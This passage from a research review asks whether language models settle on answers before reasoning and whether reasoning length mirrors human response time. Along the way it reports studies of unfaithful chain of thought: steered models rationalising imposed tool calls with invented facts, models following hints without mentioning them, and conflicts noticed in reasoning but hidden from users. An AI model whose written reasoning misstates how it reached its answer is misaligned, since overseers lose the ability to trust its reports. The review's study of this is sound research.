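| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 78% | 89% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65% | 90% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly on the two tasks where reasoning did not affect accuracy, and least well on the task where reasoning helped most. In the other four models, its AUC on logical deduction was only 0.69 to 0.78.

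*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has much harder science questions. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers compared three predictions of the model's final answer: one from a probe, one from a forced answer, and one from a monitor, another language model that read the text so far. The monitor could also reply that the text didn't yet indicate an answer.

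On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's improved during the reasoning, where a score near 0 means they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

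Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident in its answer but the text doesn't show it. Rewarding a model for correct final answers gives it no incentive to state its likely answer early, so this gap need not involve the pretence that the word suggests.

Boppana and colleagues also checked whether moments of apparent doubt, such as backtracking, reflected real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout. These responses contained 2.0 such moments per 100 paragraphs, compared with 4.5 in the rest. The researchers conclude that expressions of doubt usually reflect real uncertainty, though the model still produced some when the probe was confident throughout.

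### Steering a decision and reading the explanation

If a model has decided before it starts reasoning, changing its internal state might change the decision, and the text should then show how the model explains a choice imposed on it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Therefore I am. I Think* with two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call an available tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one.

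A probe could predict the model's decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Its accuracy fell early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. Its prediction before the reasoning began matched its prediction at the end more than 80 percent of the time.

The researchers then computed the same kind of difference between average states for cases with and without a tool call. Adding it to the model's state should encourage a tool call, and subtracting it should discourage one. They report that this flipped 7 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the results for the strongest intervention with reasoning on. Each cell covers 100 cases.

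| Model and benchmark | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

The reasoning often rationalized the new decision. For example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it noted the same problem but concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the explanations on When2Call and agreed on 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool. In 53 of them, the reasoning supported the call with invented facts or wishes, and in the other five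 it dismissed an obstacle it had just mentioned.

These results show that a model can rationalise a decision, but they are weaker evidence that the decision came first. The researchers kept intervening while the model wrote, so they altered the reasoning as well as whatever preceded it. The intervention also worked better with reasoning on. On When2Call, it made Qwen3-4B start calling a tool in 62 percent of cases with reasoning and 29 percent without. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, turning it on shouldn't have made the decision easier to change.

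Cox and colleagues ran a similar experiment and acknowledged the same problem. Their push flipped many answers, and the models sometimes invented premises to fit the new answers, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But they also applied the push during the final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly. It also rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning model they tried. A better test would apply the push only while the model reads the question.

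Models also rationalise without any interference. For *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. They looked for cases where the model switched to the suggested option without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. A probe applied before any reasoning predicted these switches about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, identified them from the full text. However, the probe may have detected that the model was uncertain, and therefore likely to follow a hint, rather than that its answer was already settled.

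### When a probe picks up the next word

Suppose a model is about to write "It could be B" but will eventually answer C. Its internal state must contain information about B before it can write that letter. A probe that seems to detect the model's final answer may instead be detecting the option the model is about to mention.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities by training two probes on the same internal states, one to predict the next candidate the model would name and the other to predict its final answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B short artificial puzzles with several possible answers and read its state just before it first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one.

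The first probe identified the next candidate 96.6 percent of the time, when guessing would give 23.4 percent. The second identified the final answer 22.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 18.6 percent. Subtracting the guessing rates gives a gap of

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

The gap was 0.58 in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. It was right 18 percent of the time sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first stated the answer in the conclusion, 39 percent at four tokens before, and 86 percent at one token before.

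*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other multi-step tasks. For instance, when a model has to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, the probability it assigns to the right answer stays flat until it has counted every digit.

But Han and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on MMLU. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by only 23. The final answer was readable even before the reasoning mentioned any option letter. When the model went on to answer incorrectly, the probe predicted that wrong answer 80 percent of the time and the correct one only about 12 percent, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

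The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. The task seems a likely reason for the different results. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on the artificial puzzles when it answered directly, so there was probably no early answer to find. Many MMLU questions, however, only require recall.

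This confound is most serious for probes applied in the middle of the reasoning. It matters less for the probes that Cox and Esakkiraja applied before the first word, because the model is seldom about to name an answer at that point. The forced answers on MMLU also show the answer settling early, and they don't depend on a probe.

A model's answer may not depend on information that a probe reads correctly from its activations. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in three training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B. Probes could detect from the model's activations whether a column involved a carried 1. Dalton then tried to change the carry inside the model, which should have changed only one digit of the answer. The more successful of two methods did this in 12.5 percent of cases at the final training stage,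 and the other never did. The written reasoning had a clearer effect. Text from the final stage raised accuracy even when Dalton gave it to the earlier versions of the model.

A probe can also pick up how difficult a problem is, which doesn't show that the model has already settled on an answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports that a probe could predict after four reasoning tokens whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, with an AUC of 0.84. The AUC fell to 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, so part of the signal was probably the difficulty of the problem.

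### Corrupting the written steps

The third method is to put errors into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows why a model may have relied on the altered steps even if its answer stays the same.

Garcia gave models worked solutions to school arithmetic problems, most of which ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the first or middle third of the solution had no effect on Qwen2.5-3B, but corrupting the last third cut its accuracy from 97 to 21 percent. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. When Garcia removed the answer line and repeated the test, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent.

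In another experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the stated answer separately.

| Reasoning | Stated answer | Qwen2.5-3B correct | Qwen3-8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The stated answer influenced the model far more than the reasoning that led to it, though this was less true of larger models. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer every time, Qwen3-14B 48 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B only 1 percent. The position of the wrong answer also mattered. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B followed it in 59 percent of cases when it came at the end of the solution, but in only 2 percent when it was moved to a line above the question.

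The models mostly copied the answer from the last line when they were given a finished solution, but they built up the answer step by step when they wrote their own. To test whether they needed the steps, Garcia interrupted Qwen2.5-3B while it was writing solutions. Its answers were right 2 percent of the time after one step, 14 percent after two, 27 percent after three and 56 percent after the full solution. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4 percent after the first step, and the figure for Qwen2.5-7B was about the same.

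Cox and colleagues also found that false reasoning can change an answer that a model can reach without reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20 percent of their answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms when they supplied false reasoning.

Garcia's result also complicates a test by Scalena and colleagues, who altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the commitment boundary, 61 percent of answers stayed the same, compared with 95 percent when they changed a fifth of those after it. They take this as evidence that the later text has little or no influence. But when they changed half of the later numbers, only 72 percent of answers stayed the same. The later text often restates the answer, so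 the model may have copied an altered number. The comparison is also uneven, because the model could still read the unaltered early reasoning when later numbers were changed, but had no later text to use when early numbers were changed.

### Which answers settle early

The evidence that models settle on an answer before writing out their reasoning is strongest for choosing a tool, where forced answers and probes agree, though the tests covered only fairly small open models. The evidence is also good for multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, and for quick judgements such as whether a statement contains an anachronism. In mathematics and in puzzles with several dependent steps, most answers appear only as the model works through the problem. Difficult science questions fall in between, since DeepSeek-R1 seemed to need its reasoning on GPQA-Diamond more than GPT-OSS did.

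Whether an answer is settled before the reasoning is written also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that a probe could read MMLU answers from the start of the reasoning in the full DeepSeek-R1, but only much later in smaller models trained on R1's reasoning. Models have become much better at answering without written reasoning since these came out, so the leading models of late 2026 probably settle many more questions before they start writing. Outside researchers can't apply these probes to closed models without access to their activations.

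If a model settles early on easy questions, that doesn't count against the two-type account, in which most first answers stand anyway. Stronger evidence against it would be a model that defends its first answer even when careful reasoning should have changed it. The hints used by Mirtaheri and Belkin come closest to testing this. The models often kept their original answers to algebra problems, where working through the steps can expose a bad suggestion. They followed the hint much more often on common-sense questions, where it is easier to find an argument for almost any option.

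## Reasoning length and internal conflict as substitutes for reaction time

Psychologists have long used response times as evidence of whether a person was tempted by a different answer, which the answer alone doesn't show. Researchers are now looking for an equivalent in language models.

Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, points out that a single response time is hard to interpret because it also includes the time spent reading the question and pressing a key. Psychologists therefore compare two versions of a task that differ in one respect, such as a conflict item and a no-conflict item with nearly the same wording. If people take longer on the conflict item, the conflict probably caused the delay. The comparison is most revealing when people still give the tempting answer, because a delay then means they registered the conflict but didn't act on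 it.

### When two intuitions compete

Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*, describe evidence that people who give a tempting wrong answer often sense that something is wrong. The default-interventionist account gives no obvious reason for this, because it holds that these people have usually failed to deliberate. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, overlooking that it was Noah's ark. They were less confident in this answer than in their correct answers to ordinary questions. Their confidence dropped even when they had to answer by a strict deadline while keeping something else in mind, which left little room for deliberation.

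Intuition can also supply the right answer. Suppose a study includes 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers, and one participant is strong. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers make a technician more likely. *Contra Kahneman, your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic* (Jarrett, 2016) reports that Bence Bago and Wim De Neys gave hundreds of people problems like this. They used the two-response method, and in one experiment people had three seconds to give their first answer. People gave two wrong answers about half of the time, were right immediately about 30 percent of the time, and corrected a wrong first answer only 10 percent of the time. On these figures, deliberation accounts for about a quarter of the correct final answers.

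Some people may have deliberated within the deadline, and with two options, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. But people responded differently to conflict and no-conflict items, so they weren't just guessing.

In De Neys's revised theory, a question can prompt several intuitions at once, including logical ones, and these differ in strength. If one is much stronger than the rest, people give that answer and rarely change it. If two are about equally strong, people feel less sure and are more likely to deliberate. In the experiments, people who were less confident in their first answer did spend longer on the second and changed their answer more often.

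A long response time doesn't mean that deliberation worked. Beucler and De Neys report a large meta-analysis in which thinking longer did little to correct the errors of the most biased people.

### What can stand in for time

A forward pass takes nearly the same time for an easy question as for a hard one of the same length, so timing a direct answer reveals almost nothing. Researchers can instead measure how close the model came to giving a different answer, using the gap between its two most probable answers:

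gap = log P(most probable answer) − log P(second most probable answer)

A model that gives "5 cents" a probability of 51 percent and "10 cents" 49 percent has a log-probability gap of 0.04. With probabilities of 95 and 1 percent, the gap is 4.55. Davidson notes that Lampinen and colleagues found larger gaps on the logic problems that people answered faster. A small gap can also occur without conflict, when a model has no basis for choosing an answer and spreads its probability across several options.

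For a reasoning model, researchers can count reasoning tokens. The model runs another forward pass for each token, so the count roughly measures how much computation went into the answer. Calvin Lai, a psychologist who has used this method, writes in *When AI Hesitates* (2026) that "more reasoning tokens means more effort."

### Whether models reason longer where people are slower

MIT News reported in November 2025 that reasoning models need the most processing on the kinds of problems that take people longest. The study, by de Varda and colleagues, compared human response times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and visual puzzles. Within individual tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, so reasoning length accounted for 12 to 79 percent of the variation in human times. When times and lengths were averaged by task, the correlation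 across the seven tasks was 0.97.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, summarise three objections to the study:

- Vankov and colleagues argued that models may simply have learned how much to write for each type of problem. They found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote at length even about 2 + 2.
- Yueqing Hu argued that the text may not reflect the computation that produces the answer.
- Dujmović compared the match to the one between a bird and a car, which can behave alike without working alike.

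De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim is only that people and models divide their effort among problems in similar ways. This is much weaker than claiming that models deliberate as people do, and the data support it better.

Hu and Wang then tested whether the match depends on how much reasoning the user requests. They gave six of the tasks to GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort, and the average correlation with human times was about 0.5 at every setting. But the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, and made almost no difference on arithmetic. By Hu and Wang's own criterion, the stable correlation is therefore weak evidence that the match doesn't depend on requested effort. They interpret the setting as an upper limit, and suggest that the model learned during training how much to write about each problem.

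Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, and both models came from one family. The effort setting has a far larger effect in some other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that in one shopping-style choice task, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. Repeating the experiment on such a model would be more informative.

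Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are better evidence that length follows the work a problem requires. The models wrote more when, for example, a sum had three numbers instead of two or required a carry. Of 48 such comparisons, 47 went in the expected direction, although the three effort settings produced such similar text that the number of independent comparisons is closer to 16. Carrying reliably slowed people when the sums used digits but not when they used words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same pattern, which wouldn't happen if the model wrote a fixed amount about every sum.

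### Separating difficulty from the length of the question

People take longer to read a longer question, and a model may write more about one, so response time and reasoning length could rise together even if neither reflected difficulty. Arthur (2026) controlled for question length in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. In the experiment, 120 people read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance.

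Question length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with human response times. Arthur removed its effect from both reasoning length and human times, and the two were still correlated in all seven reasoning models, from 0.23 in Qwen3-32B to 0.55 in GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging over 25 runs raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55, so reasoning length from a single run is a noisy measure.

The match may not require a reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20 when Arthur told it to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps any model that writes out its reasoning tends to write more about questions that people find hard.

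Davidson went further by controlling the difficulty directly. 1,854 people and six reasoning models chose which post in each pair of invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. The choice was easy when only one post contained a racist slur, but when both contained the same slur, people and models had to weigh other details, such as the topic and the replies. On these harder pairs, people took 31 percent longer, and the models wrote from 51 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306 percent (Qwen 3.5 9B) more.

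For individual decisions, the correlation between human decision time and reasoning length was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of slurs, because averaging removes most of the variation between individual people and posts. Reasoning length can therefore help identify which kinds of case are hard, but it poorly predicts how long a person would take over a particular case.

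### An implicit-association test for reasoning models

The Implicit Association Test measures how readily people link two ideas. In one version, people sort faces and words using two keys. At first, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share the other with unpleasant words, and then the pairings switch. Most people respond faster to the first arrangement, and psychologists treat the difference as a sign of an automatic association.

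In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026), Lee and Lai adapted the test by counting reasoning tokens instead of seconds. Each prompt listed the words for each category and gave instructions for sorting them. In the compatible condition, for instance, the model had to sort men under career and women under family, and in the incompatible condition it did the reverse. The model then received one word, such as "Steve", and had to name the category.

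Lee and Lai ran ten such tests with 20 wordings of the request, making 12,920 calls to each of the three models they accessed through a developer's service. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens in six of the tests, with the compatible condition first.

| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 64 → 126 | 196 → 259 | 106 → 194 | 238 → 441 | 232 → 253 |
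| Instruments or weapons, pleasant or unpleasant | 59 → 143 | 190 → 244 | 88 → 181 | 243 → 401 | 219 → 249 |
| White or Black Americans' names, pleasant or unpleasant | 330 → 522 | 222 → 230 | 140 → 149 | 295 → 317 | 386 → 339 |
| Men or women, career or family | 70 → 99 | 177 → 209 | 94 → 108 | 175 → 181 | 280 → 213 |
| Mental or physical illness, temporary or permanent | 94 → 94 | 216 → 209 | 124 → 128 | 305 → 352 | 194 → 185 |
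| Young or old people, pleasant or unpleasant | 88 → 131 | 213 → 238 | 113 → 121 | 246 → 270 | 207 → 219 |

Most models usually wrote more when the instruction went against the familiar association. The effect was strongest in o3-mini, which used 53 percent more tokens on average. On the illness test, however, only Qwen3-8B clearly wrote more, and its results on the age test varied too much to show a reliable difference.

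Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more in the compatible condition on seven of the ten tests, including all those about race and gender. Lee and Lai suggest that its safety training caused this. Its reasoning included "IAT", the test's abbreviation, in about 16 percent of cases, and often included discussion of bias. But the abbreviation appeared nearly three times as often in the incompatible condition, where the model generally wrote less on the race and gender tests. Recognising the test is therefore not a simple explanation for the reversal.

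Claude refused 21 percent of the requests, gpt-oss-20b 19 percent and o3-mini 6 percent, almost always on the race tests. Refusals tended to be long, so Lee and Lai left them out of the main analysis. Most of o3-mini's refusals came in the incompatible condition and most of Claude's in the compatible one. Including refusals made o3-mini's racial effects larger.

The comparison with automatic bias in people is weaker than the name of the test suggests. People have to respond as fast as they can, while the models had no time pressure and did their extra work in written reasoning. A model told to sort insects as pleasant may write more because it is checking that it has understood an odd instruction. The tests about insects and weapons produced some of the largest differences, which suggests a general conflict between the instruction and what the model has learned rather than something specific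 to social groups. A third condition with arbitrary categories could show how much the model writes when it has no association to follow or contradict.

### When the first guess disagrees with the reasoning

The conflict in Lee and Lai's test comes from an instruction in the prompt, but a question alone can also produce a conflict if the model's immediate answer differs from the one it works out. When DeepSeek-R1 has to say directly how many times *r* appears in "strawberry", it answers two. When it reasons first, it counts three, then writes "Wait" and starts checking again.

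Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, tested whether such disagreements lengthen reasoning. They collected 64 direct answers to each question from three open reasoning models, measured how far these were from the model's reasoned answer, and split the questions into those with more and less disagreement. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 557 tokens on letter-counting questions with less disagreement and 736 on those with more. Across letter counting, logic and competition mathematics, the three models wrote 21 to 43 percent more text on questions with more disagreement.

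A hard question could produce both a bad guess and long reasoning. To check this, the researchers measured how much the model wrote before first reaching an answer, and found little difference between questions with more and less disagreement. Most of the extra text came after that, when the model was rechecking its answer.

The researchers also used training to change the model's first guesses. They chose letter-counting questions on which a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 had guessed well, and trained it on statements giving wrong answers to them. It then wrote 455 tokens per question, compared with 356 after training on wrong answers to other questions. On questions where its guesses had been bad, it wrote 412 tokens after training on the right answers, compared with 601 after training on other questions. Each comparison used the same test questions, so this is good evidence that a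 conflicting first guess can lengthen reasoning, at least on a simple task.

In another experiment, the researchers deleted the question as soon as the model had reached an answer, and the remaining reasoning became 31 to 53 percent shorter. They argue that looking back at the question brings back the model's first guess, but the reasoning may also have become shorter because the model could no longer check its answer against the question.

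These results resemble De Neys's theory, but in the theory two intuitions conflict before deliberation starts, whereas in the experiments a guess conflicts with an answer that the model has already worked out. When all 64 direct answers are the same wrong number, De Neys's theory would predict little deliberation, because one intuition dominates, while Dang and colleagues would predict a great deal of rechecking.

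### Signs of conflict inside the model

Conflict may also be visible in a model's internal states before it affects the length of the reasoning. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that these states differ between contradictory inputs and consistent versions of the same inputs. The difference appears in deeper layers when spotting the contradiction requires several steps or world knowledge.

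*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) compares the strength of two competing answers. In one example, a prompt states that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital. As the model reasons, the researchers copy its internal state into a separate prompt that asks for a description, and check whether the description mentions Paris or New York. They repeat this across layers and tokens, then subtract one answer's share of mentions from the other's. A score near zero means the two answers are evenly matched.

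In Gemma 3 27B, adding a false statement moved the typical score on such questions from 0.45 in favour of the true answer to 0.35 in favour of the false one. When the internal conflict was stronger, the models also followed instructions about which source to trust more closely than when it was weaker. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues see this as support for the idea that models monitor their own conflicts. A simpler explanation, which requires no monitoring, is that an instruction changes an answer more easily when the alternatives are nearly equal.

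Other signals of conflict also accompany less certain output. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B worked examples that contradicted each other. The contradictions raised the model's average uncertainty about each next token of its reasoning by 22 percent. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral-7B made less consistent choices on moral dilemmas when probes for two ethical theories disagreed, with a correlation of 0.36. According to the paper, this relationship still has to be separated from the effect of the dilemma's difficulty.

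A model can also detect a conflict without telling the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), every prompt contained a claim that contradicted what the models had learned, but only about a third of the responses pointed out the contradiction. Gemini and two open models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanations they gave the user. The psychology questions misled the models most and produced the fewest mentions of a conflict. People who say Moses took two of each animal don't mention the error either, but their lower confidence shows some sensitivity to it.

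### Difficulty, conflict or verbosity

The evidence best supports reasoning length as a measure of difficulty when comparing groups of questions given to the same model. The evidence that it measures conflict is narrower, and the best of it comes from changing a model's guesses about letter counts. Differences in reasoning length between models provide little evidence about difficulty or conflict, because some models write much more than others. For example, DeepSeek-R1 used three times as many tokens as o3-mini on the compatible flower and insect test.

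Even within one model, a longer chain of thought doesn't always mean a harder problem. According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens when squaring a number than when adding numbers and squaring the result, though it was less accurate on the two-step task. Length can also relate to success differently in people and models. When researchers compared attempts at the same visual puzzle, people spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while models wrote more in failed attempts.

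The most disputed evidence comes from puzzles that researchers can make steadily harder. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested reasoning models from early 2025 on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

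Shojaee and colleagues took this as a limit on the models' ability to reason. Alex Lawsen replied that the test partly measured how much a model could write. A full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, too many for the models' output limits, and some outputs included a note that the list was being cut short. Models did much better when they could write a short program to produce the moves. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

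The output limit can't explain every failure, because the models also failed river-crossing puzzles that take only 11 moves. Models write less on very hard problems, and people show a similar pattern: their pupils widen with effort as a task gets harder, until they give up. A quick response from either a model or a person can come from an easy problem or an abandoned one, so researchers need to record accuracy as well as effort.

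## How to design a test that can tell two processes from one

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people have two kinds of thinking, and much of the argument has been over what would count as evidence. Researchers who study language models face the same problem. They can easily find differences between the answers a model gives directly and those it gives after reasoning, but one process can produce most of those differences as well as two can.

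### The dispute over human thinking

In 2009 the psychologists Keren and Schul published a detailed attack on two-system theories. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, summarise three of its objections:

- Features such as speed and effort vary by degree, and nobody has said where to divide them.
- The features don't occur together in the way the theories claim.
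- The two supposed systems don't operate independently of each other.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer put numbers on the second objection. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁶, or 64, ways. If there were two types of thinking, each with a fixed set of features, only two of those combinations should occur. They say nobody had seriously tested this prediction.

In their theory, all judgements follow rules of the form "if this cue, then that judgement", and people can apply the same rule intuitively or deliberately. For example, one person may simply feel that the tennis player whose name they recognise will win, while another deliberately uses name recognition to predict the winner. People choose among the rules they know, and when they are short of time or attention, they can apply only the easy ones.

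Dual-process theories usually describe one type of process that is intentional, controllable, conscious and mentally demanding, and another that is none of these. In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that this division lacks empirical support and contradicts well-established findings.

Evans and Stanovich had already given up the long list of features. They replied that a theory needs only one feature that separates the two types, and that no theory in psychology could meet a demand that all the features align perfectly. With Pennycook, De Neys and Thompson, they made the same reply to Melnikoff and Bargh, who answered in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a defining feature unrelated to anything else predicts nothing. Melnikoff and Bargh also quoted passages in which the same psychologists still described Type 1 processes as fast and undemanding.

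That criticism works against a bare definition, but Evans and Stanovich also make predictions. For example, they predict that people of higher ability will do better only when a problem needs hard abstract reasoning and they are motivated to do it. In one study they cite, people of higher ability resisted believable but invalid conclusions only when told to reason logically. On the card-selection task, they largely lose their advantage when realistic content makes the right answer easy to see.

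Evans and Stanovich draw evidence from brain imaging, differences between people, and experiments that try to disrupt only one type of thinking. The experiments are the easiest to copy with a language model. When people judge syllogisms in a hurry, or while holding something else in memory, logic influences their answers less and believability influences them more. Evans and Stanovich argue that if hurrying only made the task harder, people would guess more, and both influences could shrink.

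Kruglanski and Gigerenzer can explain this too, because hurried people would fall back on an easy rule, such as accepting what sounds true. Evans and Stanovich find that implausible for two reasons. Different brain regions are active when people answer from logic and when they answer from belief. Most people can also explain the reasoning behind a correct answer, but Evans and Stanovich know of nobody who gave believability as the reason for a wrong one. Neither argument applies easily to language models, because a model uses the same layers for every answer and its explanations may be rationalisations.

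### The best case for each hypothesis about models

Arguments for two kinds of process often start with how well models perform. In puzzle experiments by Shojaee and colleagues, ordinary models did better on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both failed on the hardest. *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) uses these results to compare ordinary models to System 1 and reasoning models to System 2, and notes that deliberation can also impair well-practised skills in people. It interprets the shorter reasoning on the hardest puzzles as a sensible reduction in effort.

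The definition that Evans and Stanovich use offers a better argument for two processes, because a chain of thought gives a model a place to write intermediate results and suppositions, which a direct answer lacks. If writing also changes how the model responds to goals and rules, the difference looks like one of kind, but if it only makes answers more accurate, extra computation would explain the difference equally well.

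Leibo and colleagues make the most developed case for one process. In their account, deliberation is a long series of pattern completions, each continuing whatever is currently in mind. This explains the effect of mental load without a second system. Rehearsing a string of digits keeps interrupting a long chain of thought, while a short chain finishes before the rehearsal can interrupt it. They cite a study in which load removed people's rationalisations of their moral judgements but not the judgements themselves.

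Leibo and colleagues also say that two-system theories have trouble explaining why deliberation sometimes increases bias. In one set of experiments, people read a table of invented results that suggested one conclusion at a glance but supported the opposite when calculated correctly. When the table was about gun control, political loyalty could lead people to the wrong conclusion, and being good with numbers could make it easier to explain away the correct one. On the pattern-completion account, a strong habit steers the whole chain of reasoning. These results are a problem for theories that equate slow thinking with good thinking. Evans and Stanovich don't equate the two, and they report that people also rationalise wrong answers on the card-selection task.

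The pattern-completion account is hard to test because almost any behaviour could be the continuation of some pattern. To make it testable, its supporters have to use what they know about each separate step to predict how a long chain of steps will behave.

On the continuum view, "fast" and "slow" name different amounts of the same activity. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2007 proposal by the psychologists Cunningham and Zelazo that quick and considered social judgements come from the same network and differ in how much time and reflection go into them. The experiment with the row of lights fits this view, since hurried people seemed to perform every step less accurately rather than skip steps.

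Evans and Stanovich distinguish types of thinking from modes, which are styles of Type 2 thinking that range from careless to careful. Raising or lowering a reasoning model's effort may only move it between modes. An experiment therefore has to include both direct answers and reasoning to test whether there is a boundary between them.

### Why a dissociation can come from one process

A dissociation occurs when a manipulation changes one measure but not another. A single process can produce this pattern whenever a score has a ceiling, so a dissociation alone is not good evidence for two processes.

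Suppose that a model chooses between two answers, and that one quantity, the log-probability margin *m* in favour of the correct answer, decides how often it is right:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*))

Now suppose a warning about the trap always adds 2 to the margin. If the margin is 0 when the model answers directly, the warning raises accuracy from 50 to 88 percent. If the margin is 4 when the model reasons first, the same warning raises accuracy from 98.2 to 99.8 percent, an increase too small for most experiments to detect. A researcher would report that the warning affects fast answers but not slow ones, even though it added 2 to the margin in both cases.

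Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, call such an effect a removable interaction, because it can vanish when researchers measure performance on a different scale. The usual statistical tests assume that a score rises in equal steps with the underlying quantity it measures, but accuracy can't do that because it stops at 100 percent.

Even a crossover, in which each condition wins on some of the questions, can come from one process. Here are some invented scores for the puzzles:

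| Puzzle | Ordinary model correct | Reasoning model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 88% |
| Moderate | 50% | 80% |
| Very hard | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary model scores higher than the reasoning model on easy puzzles and lower on moderate ones. But both scores fall as the puzzles get harder, so difficulty alone could be lowering both, at a different rate for each kind of model. Extra steps might lead the reasoning model to make a few careless errors on easy puzzles but prevent many larger ones on moderate puzzles.

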